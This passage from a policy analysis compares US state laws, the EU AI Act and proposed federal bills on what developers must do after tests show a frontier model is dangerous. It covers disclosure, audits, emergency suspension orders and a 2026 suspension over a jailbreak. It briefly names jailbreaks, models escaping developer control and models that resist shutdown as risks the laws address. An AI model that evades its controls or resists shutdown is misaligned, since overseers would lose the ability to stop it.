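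This is a serious argument, and it resembles Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. But every developer can make it at once, each assuming that its own decision won't change what the others release. If they all release for this reason and the defensive benefits are smaller than they hoped, each release adds to the total risk. An agreement that bound all of them could avoid much more than 9%.

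The argument also depends on an estimate of defensive benefit that is at least as uncertain as the estimate of risk. A developer that makes this argument should have to show why its model would cut the danger from others by more than a tenth, and why giving the model only to defenders wouldn't achieve most of that reduction with less added risk.

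## What laws and bills require after a dangerous finding

If a developer releases a model with weak safeguards after tests show that it could help people make a biological weapon, what the law requires depends on where the developer operates. The main American state laws require the developer only to publish the finding and follow its own written policy. The European Union requires it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Much of the argument in Congress is about whether an official or a judge should be able to order the developer to withdraw the model.

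### Disclosure and a company's own promises

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the fine is $1 million per violation, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

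SB 53 doesn't prohibit the developer in the example from releasing its model, but when it does, it has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and can't lie about the danger. Whether the developer breaks the law depends mostly on what it has promised. The release is a violation if the developer's framework rules out releasing such a model until a red team has failed to break the safeguards, but probably not if the framework only commits the company to "consider" further safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used noncommittal wording like this for major steps such as pausing development.

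New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This ban resembled the one in SB 1047 and would have applied to the release in the example regardless of the developer's framework. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the ban, along with a yearly independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

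The final version of New York's RAISE Act still requires safety plans and transparency reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer must publish its transparency report no later than the day it deploys the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but nobody has to approve the report first.

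Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. A developer's framework must state the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the mitigations it applies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework must also cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer may change its framework but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A company with a dangerous model could therefore weaken its framework and release the model before publishing the change or the justification.

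Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, and the rule covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so the audit would catch a company that broke a firm promise but could pass one that had promised very little. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, because the state requires information and leaves others to judge the model.

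The audits are annual and begin in 2028, so an auditor might not examine a release until many months afterwards. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. In California, SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 concerns AI auditors.

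These fines are small compared with the cost of safeguards. In the earlier example, adequate safeguards cost $50 million, fifty times California's fine for one violation. Disclosure may influence developers more than the fines do. Publishing a finding warns customers and other governments, and an injured person could use the finding in a negligence claim to show that the developer knew of the danger. But a company that must publish its findings has a reason not to test thoroughly, particularly when it also writes its own testing policy.

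### An acceptable level of risk in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify how much the developer must reduce the risk.

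The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a developer should decide what to do after a dangerous finding. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act in some other adequate way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

A signatory defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why that method is sound. When it applies the method to a model, it must include a safety margin. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must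 add mitigations and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its ability, or that the safeguards will fail. For example, GPT-6 Astra's raw score on OpenAI's practical biology questions was 17 points below the threshold, probably because the model refused many of them. A developer using a 20-point margin for missed ability would treat the threshold as crossed and would need safeguards to match.

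A signatory still chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, as companies do under their voluntary frameworks, but it must justify its choices to the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to add mitigations or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

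The developer in the opening example would probably violate Article 55, because weak safeguards against a serious danger are not adequate mitigation. If it had signed the Code, it would also have broken its commitment not to proceed. But it does not need approval to release the model, and the Commission would have to learn of the problem and investigate before it could act. Europe has the strictest duty in force, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so the remedy may come well after the release.

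### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act reached the House on 23 July 2026, with Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as its main sponsors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). A developer would have to hire an IVO if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, similar to those in the state laws.

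At least every six months, the IVO would judge whether the developer's mitigation was acceptable. Because the bill weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, a very useful model might pass despite weak safeguards. The review would cover internal use as well as release, and the IVO could see unredacted records.

If the IVO finds the safeguards inadequate, it sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, with recommended corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the opinion. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report.

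It isn't clear that the developer would have to make the corrections. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the fines of up to $1 million a day apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, withholding access or not filing a response. No provision expressly penalises a developer that responds on time but does too little. The bill refers to "corrective action obligations" and requires the Under Secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules might compel developers to act, or they might apply only to IVOs, since it is the IVOs that hold licences. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence that requires a developer to make the corrections or justify an equally effective alternative.

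The bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would be the main check on careless work. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its recommendations. The exception would give IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses.

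However, each developer would choose its own IVO and might choose a lenient one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, calls this "evaluator shopping". Its suggested remedies include having the government rate evaluators and assigning highly rated ones at random. In October, Anthropic proposed to California that developers pay into a state-run fund instead of paying their evaluators directly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). The fund would help only if developers also lost some control over who evaluates them.

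### Emergency orders

If an IVO determined that inadequate mitigation created an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, against a frontier developer of any size. The Secretary's order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

The first step would be a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary could issue it on only a preliminary determination, before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

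A provisional order would last 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings based on the facts at that time.

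These limits would prevent a temporary order from becoming permanent by default, but they would offer developers less protection at the start. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would conduct the hearing on the Secretary's own order. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until there was a final one. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales without an independent ruling on the evidence, and would never get a ruling if the Secretary let the order lapse.

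An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by releasing the model under another name. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't stop anyone else from using weights the developer had already published.

### The suspension of June 2026

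The federal government had already stopped a model without a law of this kind. On 2 June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary system that lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release, mainly for cyber and other national security dangers. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). A developer could decline the review, or release the model despite a worrying result.

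Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model, then released Fable 5 to the public. On 12 June, within days of the release, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because it had no way to limit access to American citizens only, it shut off both models for all customers.

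The government said it was concerned that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models on the market posed the same risks. AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined, so a rule that recalled any model with a known jailbreak could have removed every model from the market. A defensible rule would have to consider how much harm a jailbreak allows and how easily people can use it. If the government applied such a test to Fable 5, it didn't publish the test.

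On 26 June, the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The episode shows that the government can act quickly. If Fable 5 had been helping someone attack a power grid, a stop within 90 minutes would have been far better than a review every six months. But export controls were poorly suited to the danger. The order would have let an American criminal keep using the model while cutting off security teams in allied countries. It also came after voluntary cooperation, so other developers may doubt that early disclosure protects them. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes export controls, voluntary testing and procurement rules as the parts of a "shadow AI policy".

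The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June order, because the government could have cited a different national security concern. The bill also would not have guaranteed Anthropic a court hearing, because the controls lasted 18 days and a provisional order could last up to 45 days without a court reviewing its merits.

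### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, under which only a judge could halt a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on Politico's reporting, independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal department or official could do so.

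The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft is an early, private document, so its terms may change.

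The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June, before the government suspended the company's models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* would let an agency seek remedies when an assessment found that a model posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards active. The risk would not have to be imminent. The framework also covered automated AI research as a fourth source of danger, and it listed a court requirement as one of several options for preventing abuse.

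Anthropic has an interest in making suspensions difficult, and its experience in June gives it a reasonable argument for doing so. But in a letter to Newsom dated 15 October, it wrote that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk", according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Infobae reports that OpenAI's letter to Newsom supported shutdown controls and independent auditors but did not propose letting a government block a model.

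The powers to stop a model differ in who decides, what they have to show and how quickly they can act.

| Power | Who decides | Grounds | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No deadline |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | US Commerce Department | National security, with no published test for models | 90 minutes to comply |
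| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | On delivery, for up to 45 days before a final order |
| Anthropic's draft, proposed | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk from three sources | Depends on the court |

### Whether an "imminent" risk comes too late

An attacker may need months to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon. If officials must wait until an attack is close, they will usually be too late to withdraw the advice. They may never learn that it is close, because the attacker will try to hide it. That requirement works better for an AI agent that is already breaking into computers, since the danger is visible and stopping the agent ends it.

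The FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass harm. This can be read to require that the risk be present, even if the harm is months away. On that reading, the model in the opening example would qualify on the day of its release. A court might still require the harm to be close, reasoning that Congress must have meant something by adding "imminent". The sponsors could settle this by stating in the bill that the harm need not be close.

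People who fear arbitrary blocking can cite both the June order and a case from earlier in 2026, when the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government used its models. Under a vague standard, an official could punish a company for a similar dispute and call it a safety measure. A narrow trigger reduces this danger, but it also protects developers whose models really are unsafe.

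Review by a judge protects against abuse without narrowing the conditions that trigger a suspension, but how much harm the wait allows depends on how the harm would happen. If a model's expected harm is spread evenly over a year and a judge takes ten days to decide, the delay gives up about 2.7% (10 ÷ 365) of what a year-long suspension would prevent. That is a small loss in exchange for an independent check on the evidence. But if the developer plans to publish the weights tomorrow, or an agent is already attacking a hospital, a ten-day delay could make the suspension almost useless.

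Whether the danger is imminent is therefore a better test of whether officials may act before seeing a judge than of whether anyone may stop the model at all. Anthropic's June framework included an option under which an agency would normally have to sue, but in imminent cases could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Congress could combine this approach with the FRONTIER Act by keeping the Secretary's immediate order and requiring a judge to review it within days.

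### Proposals for a ban, and voluntary alternatives

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill comes closest to requiring developers to eliminate a risk, because the ban would apply regardless of how good their safeguards were.

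Which models the ban covers depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the model down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the ban might cover models already on sale, since several can break into simulated company networks. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could release one that was extremely dangerous in only one respect.

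The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. That could limit the damage from a runaway agent, but the developer in the opening example could comply just by having a working switch. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic argued that withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations, and that disabling one agent or customer is often more effective. This is reasonable for a local fault, but not for one in the weights, which affects every copy.

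Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also worked on a bill about catastrophic risk. In September, a bipartisan group of senators was discussing a power to block unsafe models, with decisions open to appeal in the federal courts. That proposal had not moved forward by late October. The Senate talks also included a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable precautions. Like the reasonable care requirement in SB 1047, this would let a court rule against a release even if it complied with a weak company framework, though perhaps only after harm had occurred.

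The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A developer that signed the accord would break a public promise if it released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but the accord itself creates no penalty.

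### Congress after the midterm elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Once they take control in January 2027, they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass them. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House.

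A veto is a real possibility. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates. The article also says bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act are better suited to the Senate's 60-vote rule. The Act's bipartisan advantage may be shrinking, however. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

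The main dispute is over state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says this provision targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Trahan's new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

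Developers reasonably object to answering to several states with different deadlines and forms. But the July version would also prevent a state from adding a stricter audit if the federal one proved weak. Illinois has a partial solution. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, state officials can designate federal rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and developers can then satisfy the state's requirements by complying with those rules.

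Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. If a bad result could stop the release, an audit would constrain the developer in the opening example earlier than any requirement in the state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and supports independently verified safety standards with fines for violations.

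On 4 December, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which of these ideas should become law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
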